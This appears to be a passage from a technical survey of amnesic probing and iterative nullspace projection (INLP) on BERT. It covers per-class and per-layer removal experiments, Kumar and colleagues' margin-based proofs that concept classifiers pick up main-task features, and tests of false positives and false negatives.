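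The published figures for this control also differ from those in *When Bert Forgets How To POS* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper. There, gold labels brought the fine part-of-speech tags back to 52.69%, below the original 56.98%. The published table has 59.51%, which is above 56.98%. The text of both versions describes the fine tags as not fully recovering, which fits only the earlier figure.

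### Which words suffer

An average over all words can hide large differences between them. Elazar and colleagues therefore broke down the loss from removing coarse part of speech by the part of speech of the hidden word:

| Hidden word | Loss from INLP | Accuracy before removal | After INLP | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 77.66 | 96.40 | 18.74 | 95.71 |
| Conjunction | 73.73 | 78.01 | 4.28 | 72.94 |
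| Determiner | 65.66 | 82.29 | 16.64 | 83.53 |
| Pronoun | 37.06 | 70.29 | 33.23 | 61.93 |
| Adposition | 35.93 | 73.80 | 37.86 | 72.21 |
| Punctuation | 33.68 | 80.71 | 47.03 | 81.02 |
| Other | 17.65 | 70.59 | 52.94 | 76.47 |
| Adverb | 16.14 | 39.84 | 23.71 | 34.11 |
| Adjective | 11.85 | 46.41 | 34.56 | 42.63 |
| Verb | 11.73 | 46.72 | 34.99 | 44.85 |
| Noun | 8.65 | 42.91 | 34.26 | 38.94 |
| Numeral | 6.91 | 40.32 | 33.41 | 40.19 |

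BERT's accuracy falls most on classes with few members, such as determiners ("the", "a") and conjunctions ("and", "or"), and much less on nouns and verbs, of which there are thousands. BERT's higher original accuracy on the small classes doesn't account for the difference, because the relative drop is also larger for them. Accuracy falls by 95% of its original value for conjunctions and 80% for determiners, compared with 25% for verbs and 20% for nouns.

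After the removal, BERT often put a noun or verb where a grammatical word belonged. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, it predicted "rotate" in place of "and", "say" in place of "of" and "final" in place of "a". They also ran an automatic tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The number of predicted words tagged as nouns or verbs rose from 200 before the removal to 3,982 after it, almost a third of the total.

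Elazar and colleagues conclude that part of speech matters much more for predicting words from small classes. This makes sense, because knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves only a handful of candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. But they do not rule out another explanation. "The" and "a" make up a large share of all determiners, so a classifier can do well on determiners just by detecting those two words. INLP would then delete the features that the output step needs to predict "the", whether or not BERT represents determiners as a class. The gold-label control doesn't help much here, because the label "determiner" nearly identifies the word.

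Another experiment removed one label at a time. To remove the noun label, for example, Elazar and colleagues trained the concept classifier only to separate nouns from everything else. They ran 60 rounds for every label, which makes the labels easier to compare than the six main properties, for which they removed very different numbers of directions. But 60 rounds may be too many for some labels and too few for others.

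Removing the determiner distinction lowered accuracy over all hidden words, originally 56.98%, by 5.94 points. The drop was 3.86 points for punctuation and 3.58 for adpositions (words such as "of" and "in"), but only 1.38 for verbs and 1.19 for nouns, not much more than the 0.92 points that random deletion could cause. Removing the particle distinction lowered overall accuracy by only 1.72 points, even though accuracy on particles had fallen the most in the breakdown by class, because a rare class can contribute little to the total.

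### Does BERT work like a pipeline?

The edits described so far were all to BERT's last layer. Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers, partly to test an influential account of how BERT processes language. Before neural networks became standard, language software usually worked as a pipeline. One program identified parts of speech, the next used them to parse the sentence, and later ones analyzed meaning, such as who did what to whom. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued that BERT's layers go through these steps in much the same order.

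They based this on probes with access to several layers at once. In one analysis, the probe learned a weight *s*<sub>ℓ</sub> for each layer ℓ, with the weights adding up to 1, and classified the weighted sum of the layers' vectors. The average layer, Σ ℓ × *s*<sub>ℓ</sub>, indicates where the probe found the property. For example, a probe that put half its weight on layer 2 and half on layer 6 would have an average of 4.

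The other analysis used a series of probes. The first had only the input vectors from before layer 1, the second also had layer 1, and so on up to the top layer. The improvement with each added layer, Δ<sub>ℓ</sub> = score<sub>ℓ</sub> − score<sub>ℓ−1</sub>, measures how many more words or phrases a probe can label correctly with that layer. Tenney and colleagues summarised these improvements as an expected layer, Σ ℓΔ<sub>ℓ</sub> / Σ Δ<sub>ℓ</sub>, with both sums starting at layer 1.

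Both analyses put parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues worked mainly with the 24-layer version of BERT but found the same general order in the 12-layer version. Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place and changed the label to an organisation (the team) only after they had identified the word's semantic role.

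Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and noted that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues tried to test how BERT uses a property by removing it from one layer and observing what happened further up the network.

### Properties that come back

They first checked whether a property removed at one layer stays removed in later layers. They ran INLP on that layer's vectors, let the later layers process the edited vectors, and trained new probes on each later layer. They left out dependency labels and fine-grained part-of-speech tags because removing these properties takes too many dimensions out of the vectors.

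When the words were visible, later layers largely restored coarse part-of-speech information if it had been removed in one of the first seven layers. The new probes scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below the usual accuracy for their layer, compared with 16.57 to 46.39 points below after removals in higher layers. In a talk, Elazar and colleagues called the two outcomes reversible and irreversible removal.

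The recovery may occur because the edited vectors still identify the word. Tenney and colleagues found that a probe could assign 89% of part-of-speech tags correctly from the input vectors alone, before BERT had taken any context into account. If a vector still identifies the word as "dog", later layers can use nonlinear operations to recompute that it is probably a noun.

With hidden words, the pattern reversed, and coarse part of speech was harder to restore after early removals. When Elazar and colleagues removed it from the second layer, probes on all the later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, not far above the majority baseline of 31.76%. This fits the same explanation, since the model cannot use a hidden word's identity to reconstruct its part of speech. Phrase boundaries fit it less well, since phrase starts were harder to restore after removals from the upper layers, and phrase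 ends after removals from either the lower or the upper layers. Elazar and colleagues leave the significance of these patterns to further research.

If a removed property comes back in a later layer, the experiment no longer compares BERT with and without it. If BERT had still predicted words well after part of speech was removed from layer 3, that might have been because it didn't need part of speech, or because layer 4 had restored it.

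### Where removal hurts

The last experiment measured word prediction instead. For each layer, Elazar and colleagues removed a property, ran the remaining layers of BERT, and recorded how much lower word accuracy was than after random deletion in the same layer.

With visible words, the gap for coarse part of speech was widest in layer 11, at 40.99 points. This conflicts with the pipeline account, which places part of speech in early layers. Layer 11 would not have stood out from probing accuracy alone, which was over 80% for part of speech in every layer. The gap for named entities also peaked in layer 11, at 31.09 points. Elazar and colleagues see this as agreeing with Tenney and colleagues, since both results favour the upper layers. For every property tested, removing it improved word prediction in some layers.

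When words were masked, coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again in layer 12, although probes could find it accurately only near the top layers. Named entities mattered most in layer 4, phrase starts in layers 5 and 7, and phrase ends in layer 6. This order is closer to that of a pipeline, in which part of speech comes before phrases. But Elazar and colleagues advise against comparing the two settings, because the number of dimensions removed, among other things, differed.

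"Amnesic Probing" argues that its method shows which layers are "actually responsible for processing" a property, whereas probes only show where the property is easy to extract. The recovery experiment gives a reason to doubt this. When the words are visible, BERT recovers most of the part-of-speech information removed from an early layer, but much less of what is removed from a late one. Removal from layer 11 may therefore do the most damage because only one layer remains to restore the information, even if BERT uses part of speech throughout.

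Repair cannot fully explain the peak in layer 11, because removal from layer 12 would then do even more damage. The gap at layer 12 is only 27.73 points for coarse part of speech and 9.42 for named entities. Layer 12 may make heavy use of both properties. Or it may work poorly on vectors unlike those in its training, and INLP may make vectors stranger than random deletion does. Unless these possibilities can be told apart, the peak is not strong evidence against Tenney and colleagues, who made a claim about where BERT encodes part of speech, not about where removing it does the most damage.

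### No answer to check against

The experiments establish that certain directions in BERT's vectors matter for word prediction. BERT gets far more words wrong when researchers remove 264 directions that predict coarse part of speech than when they remove 264 random ones. It remains an assumption that those directions matter because they encode part of speech. The results could look much the same if BERT predicts "the" from features specific to that word. Barez and colleagues also point out that removal tests only whether the model needs the information. Testing whether the information is sufficient for the behaviour takes a different experiment, such as activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of the model into another.

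Elazar and colleagues could not check their results against correct answers because nobody knew which of the six properties BERT uses. A drop of 32 points might be a false alarm, and the unchanged accuracy for phrase boundaries might be a miss. Measuring how often amnesic probing produces either error requires a network whose designers already know whether it uses the property.

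## Proofs about the concept classifier

Amnesic probing can wrongly indicate that a model uses a concept, even when the concept classifier is well trained. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that, under certain conditions, a concept classifier will use features that don't derive from the concept, even when the concept's own features would give it a perfect score. INLP then damages those other features, which can hurt performance on the main task whether or not the model used the concept for it. They conclude that amnesic probing is flawed because it depends on a good concept classifier.

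### Features that derive from the concept

Kumar and colleagues first define what a removal method should delete. They call a coordinate of the representation concept-causal if its value changes when someone changes the concept in the input. For example, one could change the tense of "walks" to "walked" and see which numbers in the vector change. For simplicity, they treat all other coordinates as main-task features. Removal succeeds if it deletes the concept-causal features and leaves the main-task features intact.

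A main-task feature can still predict the concept. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions, with gender as the concept. Suppose most nurses in the training texts are women. A coordinate that encodes profession will then help predict gender, even though changing "she" to "he" in a text would not change that coordinate.

The definition assumes that an edit can change only the concept. No edit can change only a word's part of speech, which is Elazar and colleagues' main example, so nobody can check directly which features are concept-causal in that case.

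The proofs make two assumptions that favour the concept classifier and seldom hold for real representations. First, the representation has separate coordinates for the two kinds of feature, *h* = [*m*, *z*], where *m* contains the main-task features and *z* the concept-causal ones. Second, *z* alone separates the concept labels perfectly. If the vectors are centred on zero and the label *y* is +1 for one value of the concept and −1 for the other, some direction *a* satisfies *y*(*a*·*z*) > 0 for every training example. A classifier can therefore reach 100% accuracy without giving *m* any weight. Kumar and colleagues call such a classifier clean.

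Earlier critics argued that a classifier will use correlated features if they improve its accuracy. Such features can't improve accuracy in this setting, so any use of *m* must have another cause.

### Why a perfect classifier uses other features

That cause is the margin, which is the smallest distance from any training example to the classifier's boundary. An example's distance from the boundary is *y*(*w*·*h*)/‖*w*‖. Many boundaries may classify every example correctly, and a maximum-margin classifier uses the one with the widest margin.

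Consider six examples with one main-task coordinate and one concept coordinate. The clean concept classifier has the direction (0, 1), so it uses only the second coordinate. Its rival has the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8):

| Example | (*m*, *z*) | Concept label | Distance, clean | Distance, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.75, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| B | (−0.75, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| C | (1, 3) | +1 | 3 | 3 |
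| D | (1, −3) | −1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| E | (−1, 3) | +1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| F | (−1, −3) | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Both directions classify all six examples correctly, but the slanted one, (0.6, 0.8), has a margin of 1.25 and the clean one only 1. No direction has a margin above 1.25, because A and B are 2.5 apart and no boundary can be more than half that distance from both. A maximum-margin classifier therefore uses the slanted direction.

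The clean classifier's margin depends only on A and B, the examples closest to its boundary. In both, the sign of *m* agrees with the concept label, so giving *m* some weight moves them away from the boundary. D and E, where the sign disagrees, move closer, but they start far enough away that this doesn't reduce the margin.

In such a case, a small tilt always increases the distance. Turning the clean direction by an angle *θ* gives (sin *θ*, cos *θ*), and the distance of A and B becomes 0.75 sin *θ* + cos *θ*. For a small angle in radians, the first term adds about 0.75*θ*, while the second loses only about *θ*²/2. At *θ* = 0.1, or roughly six degrees, the distance rises from 1 to 1.07.

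Kumar and colleagues prove the general result, for any number of coordinates, as their Lemma 3.1. Besides the separate coordinates and the perfect separation by *z*, the lemma requires the main-task features to agree with the concept on the examples closest to the clean classifier's boundary. That is, some direction *e* must satisfy *y*(*e*·*m*) > 0 for all of these examples. The maximum-margin classifier then has the form *w<sub>m</sub>*·*m* + *w<sub>z</sub>*·*z* with *w<sub>m</sub>* ≠ 0. The proof tilts the clean classifier slightly towards *e*, keeping the length of the weight vector constant. This moves the closest examples away from the boundary, and if the tilt is small enough, none of the others comes too close.

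### What the first projection does

Kumar and colleagues work out the consequences for INLP in their Theorem 3.2, which the six examples can illustrate.

Suppose the main-task classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate, predicting one profession when *m* is positive and another when *m* is negative. It never uses *z*, so removing gender should leave its predictions unchanged.

The component of C = (1, 3) along the slanted direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. INLP subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The first coordinate is now negative, so the predicted profession flips. D = (1, −3) has the same profession but the opposite gender. Its component is −1.8, so the edited vector is (2.08, −1.56). The first coordinate is still positive, so the predicted profession stays the same.

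| Example | Original | After slanted removal | Predicted profession | After clean removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.75, 1) | (0, 0) | undetermined | (0.75, 0) |
| B | (−0.75, −1) | (0, 0) | undetermined | (−0.75, 0) |
| C | (1, 3) | (−0.8, 0.6) | flips | (1, 0) |
| D | (1, −3) | (2.08, −1.56) | unchanged | (1, 0) |
| E | (−1, 3) | (−2.08, 1.56) | unchanged | (−1, 0) |
| F | (−1, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) | flips | (−1, 0) |

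Removing the clean direction (0, 1) would have changed none of the predictions. After the slanted removal, the first coordinate is 0.64*m* − 0.48*z*. The main-task classifier's weights haven't changed, but its predictions now depend on gender because the removal has mixed gender into the coordinate it uses. An experimenter who saw its accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that it had used gender before the removal.

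Elazar and colleagues' gold-label control wouldn't reveal the mistake at this stage. A retrained output step could add 1.44 to the new first coordinate when the label is +1 and subtract 1.44 when it is −1, which would make the sign correct again for all six examples. The label restores performance only because it undoes the mixing, but the recovery would seem to confirm the false conclusion.

The theorem also covers a more extreme case, in which the concept classifier gives the concept features no weight (*w<sub>z</sub>* = 0). INLP then leaves the concept untouched and damages the main-task features instead. If there is only one main-task coordinate, the first round deletes it. Kumar and colleagues consider a zero weight very unlikely, since the main-task features would have to separate the concept labels perfectly and with a wider margin than any classifier that uses the concept features.

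### Why further rounds do not repair the damage

After the slanted removal, A and B are both at (0, 0), although they differ in profession and gender. Every later step receives the same vector for both, so it cannot distinguish them. In general, a projection maps many different vectors to the same point, so it has no inverse. Kumar and colleagues use this fact to prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo the mixing.

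In the example, the first removal leaves all six vectors on one line, but a new concept classifier can still get five of the six labels right, well above the baseline of three. INLP therefore runs a second round and removes the only remaining direction. All the vectors are now zero, so the main-task classifier gives the same answer every time. The gold-label control becomes more informative after this round. The label alone predicts the profession correctly for only four of the six, and this partial recovery suggests that INLP also removed other information.

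The last part of Theorem 3.2 generalises this outcome. Each round of INLP shortens a vector if the new classifier's direction is not a combination of the earlier ones and the original vector has a component along it. Enough rounds can reduce the representation to zero. Shrinking every round does not guarantee this by itself, but INLP runs out of dimensions if it keeps finding independent directions, as it seems to have done with the dependency labels of hidden words.

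This does not always happen. Kumar and colleagues expected the vectors in their experiments on real text to shrink to zero, but they report that the vectors only became shorter. They suggest that the representations also contained features uncorrelated with the concept, which INLP would not remove.

A clean classifier in the first round would not have solved the problem either. Deleting (0, 1) leaves only *m*, whose sign still matches the concept label in four of the six examples. That is above the baseline, so INLP would train another classifier and delete *m* as well. The stopping rule cannot distinguish remaining concept features from main-task features that happen to predict the concept. Achieving linear guardedness in this example requires altering *m*, whether or not the method trains a classifier.

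### When the hardest examples do not agree

The lemma depends on the main-task features agreeing with the concept on the hardest examples. A simpler data set from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that a general correlation between the two is not enough. Lemma 3.1 extends that paper's result. The paper studies why an image classifier that should recognise cows and camels by their shape also relies on the background, which is usually grass for cows and sand for camels.

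The simplest case has four kinds of example, cows and camels on grass and on sand, with one coordinate for the animal and one for the background. All four are equally far from the boundary of a classifier that uses only the animal. Tilting this boundary to use the background too would move it farther from the cows on grass but closer to the cows on sand, so the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. The result would be the same even if 99% of the cows stood on grass, because the margin depends on which combinations occur, not how often they do.

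Deleting A and B, the two of the six examples that slanted the concept classifier, leaves such a set. The clean direction (0, 1) then has the widest margin, and INLP's first projection does no harm.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the agreement condition is both necessary and sufficient if the concept has only one coordinate. With more coordinates, they prove only that it is sufficient, and it is not necessary, because a concept classifier can then use main-task features even without agreement. Suppose the hardest examples with label +1 are (2, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), where the first number is the main-task feature, and those with label −1 are their mirror images. The main-task feature has the wrong sign in half of these examples. The clean classifier has the direction (0, 1, 0) and a margin of 1, but the direction (2, 13, −3), which uses the main-task feature, gives a margin of about 1.04.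 This is possible because the second concept coordinate can compensate for the wrong signs.

Nagarajan and colleagues identify a second, statistical cause of failure, which does depend on how common each combination is. A classifier trained by gradient descent for a limited time may not have reached the maximum margin, and it may then rely on the background even in the four-way case.

### How strong the other assumptions are

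Part-of-speech information in BERT does not meet the condition of perfect separation. Elazar and colleagues' linear probe mislabelled some words, so evidently no linear classifier can separate the tags in the final vectors without error. The lemma therefore does not apply as stated. But when concept features are imperfect, a classifier can also become more accurate by using features correlated with the concept, so failing the condition is unlikely to make a real concept classifier rely less on those correlated features.

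The assumption of separate coordinates is equally strong. It makes it possible to identify exactly which weights are wrong, and it guarantees that a clean projection exists. The theorem does not cover representations in which part of speech and tense share directions, where clean removal is less likely.

The support vector machines that Elazar and colleagues used come close to maximum-margin training, although they must trade the margin off against errors when no line can separate the data. Logistic regression, another common choice, approaches the maximum-margin direction on separable data if training continues indefinitely.

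Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to logistic regression, which keeps it from reaching that direction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar bias remains. If the vectors vary widely along a direction, a small weight there changes the score a lot, so the penalty favours directions with high variance. If a direction's variance is four times as large, the penalty for the same effect on the score is a quarter as large. A concept classifier will tend to use main-task features if these vary more than the concept's own.

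Holstege and colleagues counter this bias by whitening the data before training, transforming the vectors so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. They prove, for an artificial data set, that whitening shrinks the weight on the unwanted feature but doesn't eliminate it. With the settings of their simulation, where the unwanted feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, their formula gives the unwanted feature about 2% as much influence on the score as the wanted one.

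They aimed to make classifiers more robust, and it is uncertain how much whitening would help INLP. Whitening removes the advantage of the features that vary most, which may be the concept's features. In the six-example set, the concept coordinate *z* varies more than the main-task coordinate *m*. Whitening would change the concept classifier's direction from (3, 4) to (8, 7), giving more weight to *m* than to *z*.

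Kumar and colleagues list their theory's assumption of a frozen representation as a limitation. This doesn't limit its use for amnesic probing, because Elazar and colleagues keep BERT's weights fixed on purpose. The proofs also assume a concept with two values, but coarse part of speech has more than two, and INLP deletes up to twelve directions per round for it.

A more serious gap is that Lemma 3.1 shows only that *w<sub>m</sub>* is not zero, without setting a minimum size for it. With the direction (0.1, 0.995), for instance, the edited first coordinate would be about 0.99*m* − 0.1*z*, and a prediction would flip only if *z* had the same sign as *m* and was at least about ten times as large. The mixing that Theorem 3.2 proves may therefore be too slight to change any predictions. The theorem doesn't imply Kumar and colleagues' claim that the main task's accuracy will drop after the first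 projection. They rely on experiments to show that the damage is large in practice.

They also prove a result beyond INLP, for adversarial training, where the network learns to defeat the concept classifier. Under similar assumptions, a representation that still depends on the concept can give the main task a wider margin than a properly cleaned one, without making the concept classifier any more accurate. From the results for INLP and adversarial training, they conjecture that any other method based on probing classifiers will fail in similar ways. Lemma 3.1 gives this some support, because it concerns the classifier and not how the experimenter uses it. But another method might train its classifier on data chosen to break the correlation, or use the learned directions differently, and each such method would need its own proof.

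### Accuracy and purity

INLP uses accuracy both to train its concept classifiers and to determine when to stop. Amnesic probing also needs the classifiers to be pure, meaning they use only the concept's own features. In the six examples, the clean and slanted classifiers are equally accurate, but removing the clean classifier's direction changes no predictions, while removing the slanted classifier's direction flips two and leaves two more undetermined.

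An impure classifier still does well on new text that has the same correlations as its training text. Exposing it requires examples whose main-task features point strongly toward the opposite label. At (2, −1), for example, the concept label is −1, but the slanted classifier's score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so it predicts +1.

We also can't tell whether features are the right ones from how well they separate the labels. *FiLoRA* (2026), a paper on controlling which features a model relies on, compared genuine features with merely correlated ones on several data sets. The two separated the labels almost equally well, and in several cases the correlated features matched or outperformed the genuine ones.

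An ordinary probe does not need purity if it is only meant to show that one can predict part of speech from BERT's vectors. It can show this whether it relies on features of verbs in general or recognises "ran" and "walked" individually.

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues train a purer concept classifier on only examples with the same main-task label, which makes the main-task features less useful for predicting the concept. This is practical when the main task has two labels. In Elazar and colleagues' experiments, the main-task label is the word itself, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech. If the word were held constant, a classifier could learn little except from ambiguous words such as "love".

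## Tests where the right answer is known

Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested how much damage INLP does in practice by running it on main-task classifiers that had no opportunity to learn to use the concept. Removing the concept should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged, so if accuracy falls, amnesic probing has produced a false positive.

### Classifiers with no reason to use the concept

The experiments in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* keep the concept constant while the main-task classifier learns, much as Ravichander and colleagues did with tense. They cover four data sets:

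| Data set | Main task | Concept | Training examples for the main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain number words? | Length of the text | Texts of one length |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Does the second sentence contain a negation word? | Pairs without negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
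| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | Tweets labelled as by white authors |

Negation words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" are a known shortcut in MultiNLI, because they occur more often when the second sentence contradicts the first. A classifier trained on examples without these words cannot learn this shortcut.

For MultiNLI and the tweets, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, together with a linear main-task classifier, and then froze both. They used INLP to edit the vector that RoBERTa passes to the classifier.

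Each synthetic text consists of ten random number words, such as "fifteen", or ten other words, such as "harry" and "cloud". The experimenters lengthen a text by adding the word "pad" ten times. They represent each text as the sum of its words' GloVe vectors, so the padding always adds the same vector. They can therefore change a text's length without changing anything else, which is not possible with part of speech.

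A concept classifier needs examples with both values of the concept, so INLP ran on separate data in which both occurred. Kumar and colleagues varied how closely the concept label and the main-task label went together in these data. They measured this with κ, the share of examples in which the concept has the value that usually goes with the main-task label. At κ = 0.8 in MultiNLI, 80% of the pairs either contain a negation word and a contradiction or contain neither. The other 20%, which Kumar and colleagues call the minority group, have one without the other. At κ = 0.5 the concept gives no information about the main-task label, and at κ = 1 it determines the label.

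### What INLP did to them

On the synthetic texts, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every κ, and sooner when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, it fell to 50% at every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter tasks, it ended below 60% except at κ = 0.5. Results were similar with BERT in place of RoBERTa.

On the real data, a concept classifier scored about 50% before any removal when κ was 0.5, so the vectors showed no trace of the concept. Its accuracy rose with κ because the vectors encoded the main-task label, which predicts the concept more accurately as κ increases. At κ = 0.8, a classifier that predicts a negation word exactly when the label is "contradiction" is right 80% of the time. Someone using an ordinary probe would therefore have concluded that the vectors encode negation. INLP then deleted the directions that the concept classifier had learned, which were those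 of the main task.

INLP's usual stopping rule gives little protection to main-task features that predict the concept, because it does not distinguish them from the concept's own features. *Null It Out* also allowed for stopping when main-task performance drops, but Kumar and colleagues found that this can be worse than removing nothing. With synthetic texts and κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after six or seven rounds. By then, adding or removing the padding changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. INLP had made the classifier depend on length, as the mixing in Theorem 3.2 predicts.

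Researchers can't usually edit a concept in the text so cleanly, so Kumar and colleagues propose a substitute, the spuriousness score. It compares a classifier's accuracy on the minority group with that of a clean classifier:

ψ = |1 − accuracy on the minority group / clean classifier's accuracy on the minority group|

If the clean classifier gets 90% of the minority group right and another gets 45%, the second has a score of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues also score concept classifiers this way, swapping the two labels and using a concept classifier trained on examples with a single main-task label as the clean one. On the synthetic texts, the concept classifiers' scores rose close to 1 in the early rounds, which means they got nearly all of the minority group wrong, as they would if they relied on the main-task label alone.

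The score has to be read together with overall accuracy, because a main-task classifier that guesses at random can score 0.44 without using the concept at all. It gets 50% of the minority group right, compared with 90% for a clean classifier. On synthetic texts, Kumar and colleagues compared the score with the effect of changing the length directly. The two measures correlated strongly (0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise), but these correlations are for adversarial training, not INLP.

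### How far the result carries

The main-task classifier in the MultiNLI test may still have used negation, because the list of negation words does not include "not". A classifier trained without "never" and "nobody" could still learn that "not" suggests a contradiction. Since RoBERTa's earlier training taught it that these words are related, it might then treat the others the same way. The synthetic texts avoid this problem because Kumar and colleagues could change the length and check that this didn't affect the original classifier's output.

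The concept classifiers were also weaker than those of Elazar and colleagues. On the real data, Kumar and colleagues trained each one for a single pass, with the small learning rate they had used to fine-tune RoBERTa. Classifiers trained so briefly mostly pick up features that vary a lot, and fine-tuning had probably made the main-task label the most prominent feature in the vectors. A better-trained classifier might have found traces of negation at κ = 0.5 and relied less on the main task at κ = 0.6. It would not have fully avoided the problem, because even a clean first projection leaves main-task features that predict the concept.

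In their main experiments, Kumar and colleagues froze both the encoder and the main-task classifier during removal, as in amnesic probing, so their critique is not limited to models that can be fine-tuned to use a property. They also ran a separate version in which they retrained the main-task classifier after every round. Retraining hid some of the damage rather than causing it. The damage was smaller than with a frozen classifier, though accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8. When the retrained classifier's accuracy first dropped on the synthetic texts at κ = 0.8, its probabilities shifted by about 10 points with the length of the text.

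These experiments are strong evidence that INLP can produce false positives when the concept and the main-task label are correlated in its training data. They also suggest balancing the data so that κ is 0.5 as a precaution. This works when the concept and the main task each have two labels, but not for part of speech, which the word itself usually determines.

### Would the controls have caught the error?

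Kumar and colleagues do not report either of Elazar and colleagues' controls for these experiments, but one can work out roughly what the controls would have shown.

The random-direction control would almost certainly not have revealed the error on the real data. The experiments ran for about 19 rounds, and a classifier with two labels contributes at most two directions per round, so INLP deleted at most about 38 of RoBERTa's 768 directions. Deleting 38 random directions removes, on average, only 5% of the squared length along any given direction, including the one that the main-task classifier uses, so accuracy would hardly have changed. INLP reduced accuracy to 50% on MultiNLI, and under the control's rule, that difference counts as evidence that the classifier used negation.

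The gold-label control depends on κ. Suppose that the original accuracy was 90%, that both labels are balanced, and that INLP has removed everything the main task needs. A retrained output step that receives the concept label can then do no better than predict the main-task label that usually goes with it:

| κ | After INLP | After INLP, with gold concept labels | Verdict by Elazar and colleagues' rule |
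|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 60% | Some of the harm comes from losing other information |
| 0.8 | 50% | 80% | Some of the harm comes from losing other information |
| 0.9 | 50% | 90% | The main task uses the property |

All of these verdicts are wrong, since the original classifier did not use the concept. At κ = 0.6, the weak recovery would at least make a careful experimenter suspicious. At κ = 0.9, the control would wrongly confirm the false positive. The control therefore fails where the correlation is strongest, which is also where INLP destroys the main-task features fastest.

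Splitting the recovered accuracy by group would reveal the mistake. An output step that uses only the concept label gets every majority-group example right and every minority-group example wrong, whereas the original classifier would have done well on both groups.

The control should work better for word prediction, except with small classes such as determiners, where the label nearly identifies the word.

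### A task that requires the property

A classifier that ignores the concept can only expose false positives. To test for false negatives, Rozanova and colleagues chose a form of natural language inference that requires two particular properties to solve in general. Each example replaces one noun phrase in a sentence, and the model must decide whether the new sentence follows from the original.

One property is the relation between the phrases: the new phrase may be more general than the old one, more specific, or unrelated. The other is the context, which is called upward monotone if it allows a more general phrase and downward monotone if it allows a more specific one. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", so its context is upward monotone. Negation reverses the direction, and "I did not see an animal" implies "I did not see a dog". Together, the two properties determine the answer:

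| Context | More general phrase | More specific phrase | Unrelated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Follows | Does not follow | Does not follow |
| Downward | Does not follow | Follows | Does not follow |

Rozanova and colleagues tested five networks based on BERT or RoBERTa. Only two did well on the task, with about 80% accuracy, and both had received extra training on examples designed to teach this kind of inference. For each network, INLP removed the relation, the context, the six combinations of the two, or the correct answer itself. The edits applied to the final vector before the classification step. The results for the two successful networks were as follows, with all figures in percent or percentage points:

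| Property removed | First network: probe accuracy | First network: change in task accuracy | Second network: probe accuracy | Second network: change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 80.58 → 40.23 | +0.06 | 62.70 → 26.21 | +0.11 |
| Context | 87.65 → 41.43 | −0.09 | 89.79 → 46.51 | 0 |
| Combination | 64.48 → 20.53 | +0.32 | 57.64 → 8.08 | −1.67 |
| Correct answer | 78.05 → 40.56 | −1.57 | 82.80 → 57.86 | −16.53 |

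Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, neither network counts as using the relation or the context. Rozanova and colleagues consider this a failure of the method because the task depends on both.

For the context, however, unchanged accuracy may be the correct result. The test covers only the classification step, which may get the answer directly from the final vector without using the context. Removing the context also does not necessarily disturb the answer. If more general and more specific phrases are equally common, the new sentence follows equally often in both contexts, so the answer does not help a classifier predict the context.

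This defence doesn't work for the combination. The combination determines the answer, so if no linear classifier can detect which of the six combinations applies, none should be able to detect the answer. The defence works even less well for the answer, because the last step needs it. Rozanova and colleagues write that removing the answer left performance almost unchanged. That is true of the first network, but the second lost 16.53 points.

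They acknowledge that a network might solve the examples with shortcuts unrelated to the two properties, but they think this unlikely in networks that represent both properties so clearly. Even a shortcut has to produce an answer, so it can't explain why the first network did so well after INLP had supposedly removed the answer.

### Why removal may have missed it

Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too little. With only two or three labels, each round deletes a few of a vector's many directions, and the rest may still contain the same information. They point out that the phrase boundaries Elazar and colleagues tested also had few labels. The finding that BERT seemed not to use phrase boundaries when words were visible may therefore be a false negative.

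Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because INLP is supposed to repeat until it has removed every linear copy. After INLP was run to remove the answer from the first network's vectors, the network's final layer still predicted the answer far better than the probe could from the same vectors. If that layer is linear, as Rozanova and colleagues describe it, the concept classifiers must have failed to detect some of the remaining linear information. High dimensionality may have contributed, since a classifier with many directions available can fit accidental patterns in its training examples and then do badly on new ones. Under INLP, that poor score would count as evidence that the information was gone.

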